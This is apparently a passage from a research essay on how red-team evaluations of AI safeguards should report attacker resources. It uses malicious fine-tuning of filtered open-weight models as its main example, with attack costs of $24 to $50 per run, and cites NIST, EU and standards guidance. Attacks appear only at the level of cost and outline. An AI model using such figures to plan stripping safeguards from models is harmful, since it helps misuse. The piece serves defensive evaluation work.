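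A weak headline for these results would be:

> Filtering the training data makes models robust to 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning.

The paper's abstract is already better than this, since it also gives the number of tokens and the kind of text. A sound version would be longer:

> We attacked filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters in four fine-tuning runs of 305 million tokens each, all at the same learning rate. The attacker had the weights and a ready-made collection of papers on the subject that had been filtered out. Each run used about 1/1,800 of the pre-training compute and would cost $24 to $50 on rented chips. On average, the filtered models resisted these runs better than models with circuit-breaking. We don't report results for longer runs or other learning rates, and stronger attacks probably exist.

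Rosati and colleagues' result is compatible with the longer version but hard to reconcile with the short one. The longer version also lets a government see at once that the test provides almost no evidence about an attacker with $10,000.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance covers red teams' resources, but mostly in general terms. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) recommends giving red teams enough time, expertise and access to imitate realistic attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions, before they gather evidence. Qi and colleagues give similar advice.

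The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Under the code, evaluators of the most powerful models should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as engineers who can find software errors that make a model look less capable than it is. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but it doesn't set a minimum in FLOPs or queries. Companies send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full.

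EN 17640, a European standard for ordinary computer products, goes further. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that an evaluation has a planned length. It also sets requirements for reports and includes a method for calculating attack potential. A similar standard could help with AI, because two safeguards are at least roughly comparable if equally skilled people have attacked each for the same number of days. But a fixed period suits known attacks better than new ones, and many of the defences described earlier failed against new attacks.

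### Cost, secrecy and the limits of FLOPs

Academic researchers can't afford to imitate a criminal syndicate or a state when the attack would cost millions of dollars, and they should then limit their claims to the budgets they tested. But many defence papers test only attacks that cost far less than the researchers could afford. The pre-training for *Deep Ignorance* took place under a compute contract worth $476,000, while the four attack runs would have cost about $95 in total at the earlier H100 price. One per cent of the contract would have paid for about 200 such runs.

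Testing prompt attacks can also take little compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most about ten hours on a single chip to run their most compute-intensive attack on one model with one seed. Teams that need more compute can sometimes borrow it, as Hossain and colleagues did from the Center for AI Safety. Filling in the list takes almost no work once the attacks are finished, and it matters most for small budgets, which readers might otherwise mistake for large ones.

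Publishing details of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. Wallace and colleagues therefore described their methods only in outline and kept the fine-tuned models private. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they left out the totals. An attacker would learn much less from the number of FLOPs, runs or working hours than from the training data or exact settings. A developer can publish the totals and show the rest to evaluators it trusts.

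Publishing a low price might still attract attackers who would otherwise have assumed that the safeguard was strong. If the model is a closed service, the developer can repair the weakness before publishing. The developer can't repair an open-weight model after release, so the best time to measure the price is before then, when it can still decide to keep the weights private.

Many attackers will run out of data, skill or accounts before they run out of compute, so the list includes those too. A budget in FLOPs is most useful for ruling claims out. If a red team used a millionth of the pre-training compute, its results can't support a claim about attackers who could use a tenth of it.

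Reporting the other resources is only a start, because researchers don't yet know how to convert one into another. According to *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the link between the effort of collecting dangerous data and the success of the attack is poorly understood. Until somebody studies that link, a red team with excellent data can't say what resources an attacker with worse data would need.
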